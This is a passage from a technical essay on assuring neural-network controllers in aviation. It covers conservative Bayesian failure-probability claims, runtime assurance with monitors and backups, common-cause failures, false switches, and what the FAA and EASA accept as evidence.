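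A probabilistic certificate can't support quite as strong a claim, because y is above zero. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) offers a substitute. It calls a system "quasi-perfect" if its failure probability is so small that it would probably never fail in the life of the whole fleet. A reactor protection system with two demands a year for 50 years needs a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per demand to give 99 per cent confidence of no failure. A fleet of a thousand aircraft that each land 1,200 times a year for 30 years makes 36 million landings, so the same confidence needs a y of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per landing. The best published certificates for neural controllers prove a y of 10⁻⁶, which would allow up to 36 expected failures in that fleet.

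### A different worst case for each question

The prior that gives the worst failure probability for the next episode isn't the worst for other questions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that reusing it for those questions always errs towards unjustified optimism.

In an example from Bishop and colleagues' tables, an assessor gives a probability of 0.5 that the system is perfect and 0.99 that its failure probability is at most 0.0005. After 1,000 demands without a failure, they report a probability of perfection of 0.623. They calculated this with the prior that gives the highest probability of failure on the next demand. The prior that gives the lowest probability of perfection after the test puts the nonzero failure probabilities as close to zero as the stated beliefs allow, because a system that almost never fails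 is nearly as likely to pass the test as a perfect one. With that prior, the probability of perfection is 0.502, so the assessor has learned almost nothing about perfection from the test.

The bound itself is safer to reuse than the prior. Bishop and colleagues say it would be incorrect to estimate the probability of surviving m future demands as (1 − y*)ᵐ, where y* is their bound. This expression is a poor estimate but a valid lower limit, because the average of (1 − P)ᵐ over an uncertain failure probability P is never below the same expression evaluated at the average of P, and that average is at most y*. The expected number of failures in m demands, which is the quantity needed for an aviation average, is at most m × y*. For y* = 1.04 × 10⁻⁶, the expected number of failures in a million landings is at most 1.04.

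### Where x comes from

The obvious objection is that somebody has to choose x. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure probabilities. Nobody has much practice at distinguishing a model that is wrong one time in a thousand from one that is wrong one time in a hundred.

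They suggest two ways to support the number with evidence. The first uses the record of the checking process. Suppose an organisation's models contain on average 0.1 serious errors before review, and its reviews find 99 per cent of such errors. That leaves an average of 0.001 errors per model, so the probability that a model still contains one is at most 0.001. The second uses the record of earlier products from the same process, which is also the subject of *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018). Such records are short. If a company has fielded 20 certified controllers and never found a model wrong, it can exclude only error rates above 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. An assessor with no other evidence should use the left-hand column of the table.

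Even that record is uncertain, because an earlier model that seemed right may have had an error that never showed. Strigini and Povyakalo handle this by claiming only that the earlier products had very low failure probabilities, not that they were perfect. They admit that the data for such arguments are not widely available. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to test whether assessors' confidence leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation.

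An analyst can also choose a model that is easier to trust. Burns and Littlewood discuss this tradeoff for software with deadlines in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. A simpler model of the processor gives a longer, more pessimistic limit on running time, but engineers can be more confident that the limit is true. For a neural controller, suppose a detailed model gives y = 10⁻⁶ with x = 0.01, and a cruder one with wider margins gives y = 10⁻⁵ with x = 0.001. Before any flights, the cruder model is better, with a total of 0.001 against 0.01. After 10,000 clean episodes, the detailed model is better, with a total of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ against 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

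The value of x is still not measured, so the sensible course is to calculate the total for several values, as in the table, and see whether the decision changes. Raising x from 0.001 to 0.1 increases the total about fivefold with 10,000 clean episodes, and a hundredfold without any.

### Is it too harsh to assume certain failure?

The formula x + y − xy can look far too pessimistic, because it assumes that the controller always fails when the model is wrong. Model errors are usually small, such as tyres that grip a little less than assumed or gusts that are a little stronger, and they seldom make a controller crash on every flight.

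If the assessor can defend a limit w on the controller's failure probability when the model is wrong, they may use xw in place of x. In the earlier gust example, a 10 per cent error in the standard deviation multiplied the failure probability by 25. Suppose the analyst shows that no error of a recognised type raises it above 10⁻⁴, so that w = 10⁻⁴. With x = 10⁻³ and y = 10⁻⁶, the total is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. But this covers only recognised types of error. If the assessor assigns a further probability of 10⁻⁵ to unrecognised errors, with no limit on their effect, the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from the unrecognised errors.

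Once testing begins, it is too lenient to assume that the system is certain to fail on every episode if the model is wrong, because a single success would then remove all doubt about the model. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely if the model is wrong, is also too lenient, though less so. After 10,000 episodes without failure, with x = 10⁻³, it puts the doubt's contribution to the predicted failure probability at 10⁻¹¹, about 3,700 times below the worst case, even though it initially implies that half of all episodes fail if the model is wrong. Strigini and Povyakalo make this comparison to show how much a reassuring prediction can depend on the prior. They say that anyone with good reasons for a particular prior should use it, but that comparing the result with the worst case shows how much those reasons lower the prediction.

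In response to the criticism that the method is too conservative, Salako and Muhammad argue that it can be only as conservative as the assessor's stated beliefs and observations allow. If the result is unacceptable, the assessor needs to find evidence for a further belief and state it before looking at the test results.

### After a failure or a retraining

If the assessor has stated only x and y, a single failure returns the bound to 1, even after 10,000 successes. The worst prior is then one in which the controller is perfect if the model is right. The failure rules that out, leaving all the belief on a controller that nearly always fails. To avoid this, the assessor must also have stated some belief that the controller is very good but not perfect.

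Salako and Muhammad calculated what such extra beliefs buy. Their assessor wants to be 99 per cent sure of no failure in the next 46 demands, and holds beliefs that agree with a uniform prior but states them for only three ranges of the failure probability:

| Failures seen | Total demands needed, full uniform prior | Total demands needed, worst prior that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
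| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

Salako and Muhammad recall Littlewood and Wright's earlier result that, after a failure, it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the successes in the record and assume that correcting the fault changed nothing. The less cautious approach, which engineers are tempted to take, is to correct the fault, discard the record and start the test again.

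For neural controllers, the correction usually means retraining, which can alter the network's behaviour everywhere. The new network needs a new certificate, and the old network's n clean episodes are evidence about the new one only if someone can argue that it is at least as good. Suppose the assessor gives probability d to the new controller being worse than the old one. The new controller's failure probability is then at most y* + d, where y* is the old controller's bound. With d = 0.01, the new controller's bound starts at about 0.01, however long the old one flew. Clean episodes with the new network then reduce d's contribution to the bound just as they reduced x's. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes more refined "improvement arguments" of this kind.

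Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, warn that a controller that keeps learning in service can change in ways that invalidate a safety argument a regulator has already accepted. They propose recalculating confidence during operation, and try this on a drone that taxis using a network with more than two million parameters. A statistical model combines the network's estimates, the camera images and the drone's recent positions to estimate the probability that the drone is within 2 metres of the centreline. This estimate applies to the current run and is not a certified bound. A separate check looks for images unlike the training data, and the model does not use those images as evidence of position.

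Other researchers use the experience to update the verified model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses software that calculates the probability of mission failure from the probabilities of individual events. Some of those events are catastrophic, and the robots will normally have produced no examples of them because their probabilities may lie between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The paper estimates these probabilities by conservative Bayesian inference from failure-free runs. An analyst could estimate the probability of rare gusts in a certificate's noise model in the same way.

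If an airline moves its aircraft to a windier airport, a probabilistic certificate may no longer hold because gust frequencies have changed, but a proof that covers every gust up to some maximum still holds as long as no gust exceeds that maximum. Strigini and Povyakalo count this among the advantages of claiming perfection, because the claim can carry over to a new use of the product if the range of demands and the required responses stay the same.

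### Repairing a certificate after a local change

Sometimes the change affects only part of the state space, such as an oil spill on one stretch of floor. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) developed a method, *VeRecycle*, that recovers part of a supermartingale certificate's guarantee without any retraining. The analyst has to know where the dynamics changed, but not how. If V is the certificate's danger level and m is its smallest value anywhere in the changed region, the new certified probability is

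min(ρ, 1 − 1/m)

provided m is at least 1. If m is below 1, the method recovers nothing. By the gambler's argument, a run enters the changed region with probability at most 1/m, and the analyst counts every such entry as a failure. Lutz and colleagues prove that no higher figure is possible with the same certificate unless the analyst assumes something about the new dynamics.

Their main example is a robot that moves between nine rooms. One certificate guaranteed that the robot would reach the next room safely with a probability of 0.88. The guarantee fell to 0.70 after an unknown change in a nearby room where the lowest danger level was about 3.3. They tested the method on 63 combinations of task and changed room, and it was about a thousand times faster than training a new certificate, which took 15 minutes on average. When the original certificate had high danger levels in all the rooms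 the task did not use, the recovered probability averaged 0.65, compared with 0.53 for certificates trained from scratch.

Many certificates are less tidy, because nothing in training raises the danger level in places that don't matter to the original task. A longer route made of several certified stages can sometimes avoid the problem. In one case, the guarantee for the robot's original route across the building fell to zero, but the guarantee for another route through unaffected rooms was still 0.34.

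An assessor could also use the formula before anything has changed. If the model of the taxiing aircraft is doubtful only beyond 7 metres from the centreline, the assessor can treat those states as the changed region. With ρ = 0.999999 and a lowest danger level of 10,000 there, the limit on failure rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, but x no longer has to include doubt about how the aircraft behaves near the edge. For x = 10⁻³ and no flying experience, this would be worth doing if it removed more than a tenth of the doubt.

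The method cannot account for worn tyres because they change the dynamics in every state, including the initial set, where the danger level is at most 1. The analyst therefore has to certify the controller again.

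## Using a monitor and a backup to relax the controller's budget

So far, nothing else on the aircraft has protected against the neural controller's errors. Designers can add a simpler, trusted backup and a monitor that decides when to use it. This architecture, called runtime assurance, can make the controller's permitted failure rate hundreds of times higher, provided that whatever causes the controller to fail doesn't also cause the monitor or the backup to fail.

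### How the handover works

On the taxiing aircraft, the neural controller steers while a monitor reads the position, heading and speed many times a second. When these meet a switching condition, a switch replaces the controller with the backup, perhaps a conventional program that brakes to a stop in a straight line. Unlike the controller, the backup does not need to be able to taxi. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design.

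The monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches the runway edge. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the states that currently break no safety rule from the smaller set of states in which the system can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is outside the smaller set. For the backup controller, the smaller set is the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe.

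Suppose the backup takes one second to act and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, the aircraft stops after

v + v²/4 metres

At 5 metres per second, the aircraft needs 11.25 metres to stop. If the nose points 10 degrees away from the centreline, the aircraft drifts 11.25 × sin 10°, or 1.95 metres, sideways as it stops. To keep it within 10 metres of the centreline, the monitor must switch to the backup before the aircraft is 8.05 metres out. At 30 metres per second, or about 58 knots, the aircraft needs 255 metres to stop and drifts 44 metres sideways, so with that heading no position on the runway is recoverable. At this speed, even an aircraft on the centreline is recoverable only if its heading error is below about 2.2 degrees.

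The switching boundary must lie far enough inside the recoverable set to allow for sensor error and movement between checks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe how designers check that every operating point of the neural controller has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid operation there. With the backup above, they would have to forbid fast taxiing or build a backup that can also steer.

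Designs also differ in how they intervene. A filter changes the network's command only as much as safety requires. A switching design replaces the command with a planned manoeuvre and then returns control to the network. A latched design keeps the backup in charge for longer, until the system meets set criteria.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the idea to 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed the name "Simplex architecture". Its original purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), was to let engineers safely test new controllers and update control software on running systems. Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 with the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". In 2013, Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory introduced the term "run time assurance" for it. In 2015, Schierman and colleagues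 extended it to several backups and several layers of control, up to mission planning for a whole fleet.

ASTM published the first edition of its standard, F3269-17, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, F3269-21, is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM also wrote this edition for unmanned aircraft, but says it may apply to aspects of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. Besides the monitor, switch and backup, the standard describes an input manager, which checks data from untrusted sources before the other parts use it. A human may act as the backup or the untrusted controller. The worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural flight controller. Under the standard, each project's safety assessment determines how rigorous development must be.

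### The combined failure rate

Let d be the rate of unsafe demands, meaning how often per hour the neural controller takes the aircraft to the switching boundary. Let m be the probability that the monitor misses a demand, and b the probability that the backup fails after a timely handover. The protection fails on a given demand with probability m + (1 − m)b, which is at most m + b, so

failure rate ≤ d × (m + b)

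For d = 10⁻² per hour, m = 10⁻⁴ and b = 10⁻³, the limit is

10⁻² × (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

The monitor and backup bring the failure rate within the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition, which the controller alone would exceed by a factor of a thousand.

If d comes from a certificate, the certificate's unsafe set must begin at the switching boundary rather than at the runway edge. This change usually weakens the certified bound.

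The formula leaves out common causes, which are conditions or faults that defeat the controller and its protection together. If a fraction c of the controller's failures also defeat the protection, the limit becomes

failure rate ≤ d × [c + (1 − c)(m + b)]

With c = 0.01, common causes contribute 10⁻⁴ per hour and everything else contributes 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 1.11 × 10⁻⁴. A perfect monitor and backup would lower the total by only a tenth. Common causes would contribute no more than the other failures only if c were at most about 0.0011, or one controller failure in 900.

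Turning the formula round gives the highest demand rate that the controller may have:

| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Permitted d, no common causes | Permitted d, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The monitor and backup relax the controller's failure budget by a factor of about 900 without common causes and 90 with them. If there were no common causes and the controller were used once per flight, the 10⁻⁶ per run that Badings and colleagues certified on small test problems would be nearly enough even for the bottom row.

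### Why separate reliabilities are not enough

Both m and b are conditional probabilities that describe the monitor and the backup when the neural controller has failed. A supplier's test report usually describes these components under ordinary conditions, where the figures can be very different.

Suppose the backup also uses a camera, and that it fails in 10 per cent of handovers when the sun is low and never at other times. The sun is low 1 per cent of the time, so a test at random times gives a failure probability of 0.001. But low sun also causes errors in the neural controller, and 90 per cent of its unsafe demands occur then. So b is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is 90 times the tested figure. The FAA circular accordingly calls for conditional probabilities where a failure condition needs a sequence of events.

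Its list of possible common causes includes lost power, fluid contamination, errors in requirements or maintenance, and the failure of a sensor that feeds several systems. Certificates can add another common cause if they rely on the same model. For example, if the analyst certified the controller and the backup with the same model of tyre grip, an error in that model can invalidate both bounds.

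Copying the neural controller does not help, because identical networks give the same wrong answer to the same image. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main common-cause concern with digital control in nuclear plants is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor for similar reasons. These measures reduce c, but an assessor still needs evidence of by how much.

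Testing can provide some of the evidence about b. By the zero-failure rule, showing that b is at most 10⁻³ with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 handovers without a failure. At d = 10⁻² per hour, the fleet would need about 300,000 flight hours to produce that many, so engineers have to provoke handovers, for example by installing a deliberately bad network. Such a network may fail mostly in clear weather, when the backup works well, so the tests also have to reproduce the conditions in which the real network fails.

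### A certificate as the switching boundary

A certificate for the backup can bound b without any assumption about how the neural controller fails. Let V be a supermartingale certificate for the aircraft under the backup's control, with ρ = 0.999999. From a state with danger level V, the backup fails with probability at most V × 10⁻⁶. If the monitor always hands over control while V is at most 1,000, then b is at most 10⁻³.

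The monitor should forward the network's next command only if V will still be at most 1,000 at the next check. If disturbances are bounded, it can test this for the worst case. Gaussian noise has no worst case, so the probability that V crosses 1,000 between checks counts towards m.

The bound on b holds from every state inside the boundary, so the analyst does not need to know which states the network's failures lead to. It also requires disturbances after the handover to be independent of those before it. If the network lost control because the runway was icy, the backup has to brake on the same ice, and the bound is valid only if the certificate's model includes that ice.

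When the recoverable set is too complicated to calculate in advance, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) warns that a safety filter has no guarantee of correctness if its neural certificate is unverified, and proposes verifying such certificates during operation.

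Since the backup's certificate does not depend on the neural controller, engineers can retrain the network without recertifying the backup. ASTM lists such upgrades among the benefits of the architecture. Retraining may still change d or c. To avoid assuming anything about d, an assessor can use a latched backup, which allows at most one handover per run. In the worked case, the failure probability is then at most m + b, or 0.0011 per run, however bad the network is. This bound assumes that m and b hold for any network and that there are no common causes of failure.

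### No single failure may be catastrophic

For catastrophic conditions, the FAA requires more than a low failure rate. Under its fail-safe principle, designers must assume that any single element, component or connection fails during any one flight, regardless of its probability, and must ensure that the result is not catastrophic. A certified bound of 10⁻¹² per hour would not exempt a controller from this requirement. The FAA will disregard a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree could not happen, but applicants may not use probabilities to make that case.

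Suppose a single neural channel with one camera and one computer steers a large aircraft during the landing roll, and a wrong command at high speed would be catastrophic. If a fault in the camera or computer could produce that command with nothing to stop it, the design is unacceptable however good the network is.

The rule is less clear about mistakes made by a network running on healthy hardware. The circular defines errors as possible causes of failures but does not count them as failures, so an applicant might argue that the network's mistakes fall outside the rule. Even then, the single channel would still break the rule because it has only one camera and one computer. The circular also separately requires applicants to assess design errors that could cause common failures.

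The rule also changes how the 1 per cent in the worked case must be treated. Failures not shown to be independent count as one, so a shared camera that misleads both the controller and the monitor is a single failure. If the result could be catastrophic, the designers have to remove the shared cause, not just make it less likely.

Like the misaligned camera in the earlier rate calculation, a failed monitor can go unnoticed from one flight to the next. Suppose its hardware fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and mechanics test it every 100 hours. Averaged over the time between tests, the probability that it has already failed is 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the value of m in the worked case. An automatic test before every 2.5-hour flight would reduce this to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

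For hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the FAA accepts a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. It also accepts evidence that the failure cannot stay hidden for more than one flight. If a hidden failure is at that limit and combining it with a second failure would be catastrophic, the second may occur only about once in a million flight hours, as in the FAA's fault-tree example. The controller in the worked case makes unsafe demands 10,000 times as often.

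### Choosing an architectural pattern

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, compare eight ways of building a neural network into an aircraft system:

| Pattern | How it works | Main difficulty with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The network does the whole job | It must meet the whole safety requirement alone |
| Active-monitor | A monitor disconnects a wrong output or marks it invalid | Simple range checks may miss unsafe outputs, and the function is lost after disconnection |
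| Backup parallel | The main function detects its own failure and hands over | Networks are poor at detecting their own errors |
| Combined | A separate monitor switches to a backup | The monitor needs a way to recognise a wrong output |
| Runtime assurance | Trusted monitors with trusted inputs switch to one or more backups | The monitors must catch every relevant failure |
| Value overriding | A safe value replaces an estimate that is too uncertain | The network may be wrong and still report low uncertainty |
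| Function modification | A trusted step adjusts the output, for example by enlarging the box around a detected obstacle | It cannot enlarge a box around an obstacle that the network missed |
| Input partitioning | The network handles some inputs and a conventional channel handles the rest | Each channel is alone on its own inputs |

Input partitioning does not give the kind of protection described by the formula, although it resembles redundancy. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks handle most situations and a lookup table covers those where the networks perform poorly. If a network errs on an input assigned to it, the table does not correct the error. Fenn and colleagues class the arrangement as effectively a single channel. The main benefit of the networks is that they need much less memory and power than a full table.

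They also criticize a form of value overriding, proposed for cars, that accepts more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. In aviation this would use up safety margins meant for unforeseen conditions, and they think regulators are unlikely to accept it for the more critical functions.

They consider runtime assurance more promising, but set three conditions for giving the network a less rigorous development process than its monitor:

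- The reduction in rigour is limited, and designers may claim it only once, so they cannot claim it for the whole system and then again for a part.
- The monitors must correctly detect all of the network's failure conditions in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues think designers could meet the last condition by isolating the monitor from the network, but they doubt whether the other two are feasible. The second condition is stricter than the formula, which allows a small m.

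How hard the monitor's requirement is to meet depends on what the monitor measures. A monitor that checks whether a network has read an image correctly must interpret the image itself, and many monitors for unfamiliar images are also neural networks. Nagarajan and colleagues allow the monitor to track the behaviour of the larger system instead. For example, it can switch to the backup when the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline, without checking how the network read the image.

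The monitor then needs a trustworthy position from a source other than the network's camera. Jha and colleagues, cited by Fenn and colleagues, object that the main system's perception will surely be better than the monitor's. They would have the monitor use the same inputs, but then it would depend on the same camera again. A separate, less accurate sensor avoids that problem but requires a wider margin, so the monitor takes control more often.

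### Evidence from flight

The best-documented example, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects against human error. It predicts an F-16 fighter's path and compares it with a terrain map. According to Air Combat Command, it first prompts the pilot, and if the pilot does not respond, it rolls the aircraft upright and begins a 5 G climb.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 G and more than 400 knots. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called three times for a recovery. Auto GCAS took control at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

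The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and says it can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. If we read the remaining 2 per cent as m + b, it is 18 times the value in the worked case. With d = 10⁻² per hour, the failure rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. We cannot confirm the 98 per cent from the count of saves, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Even if the system had succeeded in 11 out of 11 attempts, we could rule out only failure probabilities above 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

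Tests with neural networks are at an earlier stage. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace and Boeing with a test aircraft and an intruder aircraft. A neural planner and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way to avoid the intruder. The runtime assurance software predicted the path the test aircraft would take under each plan, compared it with the intruder's predicted path and selected a plan. The scenarios included various encounter angles, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

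In a separate formal analysis of the network, the engineers confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, an error that the monitor would have to catch. Cofer reports no rates of successful recovery or false switching, so the demonstration supports the mechanism but gives no value for m or b. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a similar demonstration for a neural taxiing system, which stayed safe despite defects in the network.

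Flight experiments often use more than one layer of protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed test in which a neural controller would fly a wingman aircraft into formation. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. If the aircraft left a restricted range of flight conditions, separate safety trips would disconnect both the network and the filter. A safety pilot could also take over at any time. These layers multiply the protection only to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

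### False switches

A monitor sometimes switches to the backup when nothing is wrong, and the backup's manoeuvre can be dangerous. Hard braking on a runway may surprise a following aircraft, and a sudden climb may lead into other traffic. In one example in the ASTM standard, a German cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves the permitted area. The FAA circular requires applicants to assess unwanted operation of monitoring systems as well as missed failures.

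If false switches occur f times per hour and each causes the failure condition with probability h, they add f × h to the failure rate. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at each check. That gives 0.036 false switches per hour, more than three times the rate of genuine demands in the worked case. With h = 10⁻⁴, false switches add 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which raises the total failure rate, excluding common causes, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

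Now suppose the engineers make the monitor more sensitive, so that it misses a tenth as many demands but gives ten times as many false alarms. Failures from missed demands fall by 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but those from false switches rise by 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The total failure rate roughly triples, to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

An unnecessary stop also needs its own severity class. If it were classed as a major condition, even the less sensitive monitor would cause it at 3,600 times the allowed rate. Repeated switching near the boundary makes this worse, which is one reason to latch the backup or to return control only when the aircraft is well inside the boundary.

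Crews also respond to false alarms. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had six manual warning systems before Auto GCAS. They often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or turned them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The developers therefore required Auto GCAS to be "nuisance free". According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers later adjusted its path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude margins to widen its protection and reduce unwanted activations.

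## What aviation regulators accept as evidence

Aviation regulators accept a calculated probability for what they call a failure, such as a broken wire or a dead sensor, but not for an error, meaning a mistake in requirements, design or code. According to EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, March 2024), applicants do not quantify the reliability of software. For a digital function, their calculations include only the reliability of its inputs and of the hardware that runs it. The developers' working methods have to give enough confidence that no serious error remains.

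A certified bound for a neural controller limits the probability that the controller behaves incorrectly while its hardware is working properly. Aviation regulators have deliberately not assigned a probability to this kind of error.

### Development assurance levels

Developers must use more rigorous methods where an error could do more harm. ARP4754, a guide from the engineering society SAE International, assigns each aircraft function, and each item of software or hardware, a development assurance level from A to E. DO-178C, the airborne software standard from the US body RTCA, lists the objectives that developers must meet at each level.

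| Worst effect of an error | Level | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every statement and branch, and every condition's separate effect on a decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every statement and branch |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | No coverage of the code required |
| None | E | 0 | Nothing |

These levels are not failure rates. Level A software runs functions whose failure would be catastrophic and must occur less than 10⁻⁹ times per flight hour, but nobody claims to have shown that the software itself meets that limit. DO-178B, the 1992 edition, reports that its committee looked for a way to estimate the probability of errors left after testing and found none it could trust for this purpose.

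The architecture can lower the level an item needs. Under ARP4754, if two independent items must both go wrong to cause a catastrophe, designers may develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. A runtime assurance design could therefore combine a level C network with a level A monitor and backup.

### Errors that behave like failures

Developers of conventional software trace every line of code to a requirement and test every requirement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of the existing standards to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. Developers cannot trace a network weight's value of 0.31, rather than 0.32, to any requirement. Code coverage is hardly more useful, because the program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. A single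 test image can execute every statement, which would satisfy the coverage rule for level C.

A further difficulty is that a network goes into service with errors its developers have already counted. In conventional code, programmers correct the errors that testers find, so only undiscovered ones remain. In the Boeing taxiing study from the first section, the network gave the right answer 67.5 per cent of the time for one class of heading. Retraining might improve that figure, but developers cannot correct the remaining errors one by one.

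These errors are systematic, but over many flights they look random and, as Pai argued, occur at a rate that an analyst can estimate. That rate depends on both the network and its surroundings, so an airline that moves its aircraft from Seville to Bergen may change the rate without changing the network.

### Numbers as a supplement to judgement

Even for hardware, the FAA's circular on system design treats quantitative analysis as a supplement to engineering and operational judgement. A numerical analysis alone is generally insufficient to show that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable. The applicant also has to show that the design is fail-safe and support the argument with tests and experience of similar systems.

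A certified failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour would therefore be only one part of a larger safety argument. The FAA sometimes accepts an argument with no calculation if the system is simple and conventional and has a good service record. Neural controllers are neither simple nor conventional, so applicants who use them will need both the number and the rest of the argument.

EASA takes a similar position on machine learning. It already expects applicants to account for imprecise failure-rate data without compromising safety, and it sees no reason to relax this expectation for a neural network. The risk must be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system.

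### The Daedalean studies

EASA's present approach grew partly out of two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft cameras. According to EASA and Daedalean, the first project examined whether anyone could guarantee a network's performance and how far existing guidance applied. It produced *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* in March 2020. The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Visual landing guidance, in which a network finds the runway in a camera image, became one of EASA's worked use cases. The FAA later studied Daedalean's landing guidance in a joint project on automatic landing for small aircraft.

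The reasoning runs from a network's error rate on images to the failure rate of the system around it. The first obstacle is that engineers measure errors on the images they have, while the aircraft will meet others. The difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap, and a generalisation bound is an upper limit on it. One classical bound has the form

gap < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

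where N is the number of training images, δ is the probability that an unlucky draw of images makes the bound false, and d measures how many different patterns the type of network is able to fit. (The confidence is 1 − δ, so δ has the role that β had for sampled bounds.)

Large networks have a large d. Take d = 10,000, which is modest, and δ = 0.001:

| Training images | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
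| 100,000 | 55 percentage points |
| 10 million | 8.7 percentage points |
| 170 billion | 0.1 percentage points |

For a network that made no errors on 100,000 training images, this bound still allows an error rate above 50% in service. The 2020 report also concluded that, for large models, such bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

EASA's interim answer is to use a separate test set, which gives a limit that does not depend on d. Suppose a network badly misjudges the aircraft's position in 100 of 20,000 independent test images, or 0.5 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 1.3 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence, for a limit of 1.8 per cent. The exact binomial method gives about 0.7 per cent from the same data, so switching methods lowers the limit more here than adding a few thousand images would.

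### What EASA's objectives ask for

The Concept Paper turns this reasoning into numbered objectives, each with "anticipated means of compliance" (MOC) that an applicant could use. It is not binding, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. But EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects, so it is the best indication of what a European applicant would have to produce. In the objective numbers, SA stands for safety assessment, LM for learning management and IMP for implementation.

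| Objective | What the applicant must do | Role of a quantitative result |
|---|---|---|
| SA-01 | Assess safety, including whatever machine learning adds | Evidence of how probable each failure mode is, where the assessment has to be quantitative |
| SA-03 | Set metrics and thresholds for monitoring in service | Evidence that the design assumptions still hold |
| LM-04 and LM-14 | Provide a generalisation bound, then verify it on test data | Evidence, and the source of a safety margin |
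| LM-09 and IMP-08 | Measure performance on test data, for the trained network and then for the version that will fly | Evidence that feeds the safety assessment |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Supporting evidence: test cases come first, and formal methods may help |
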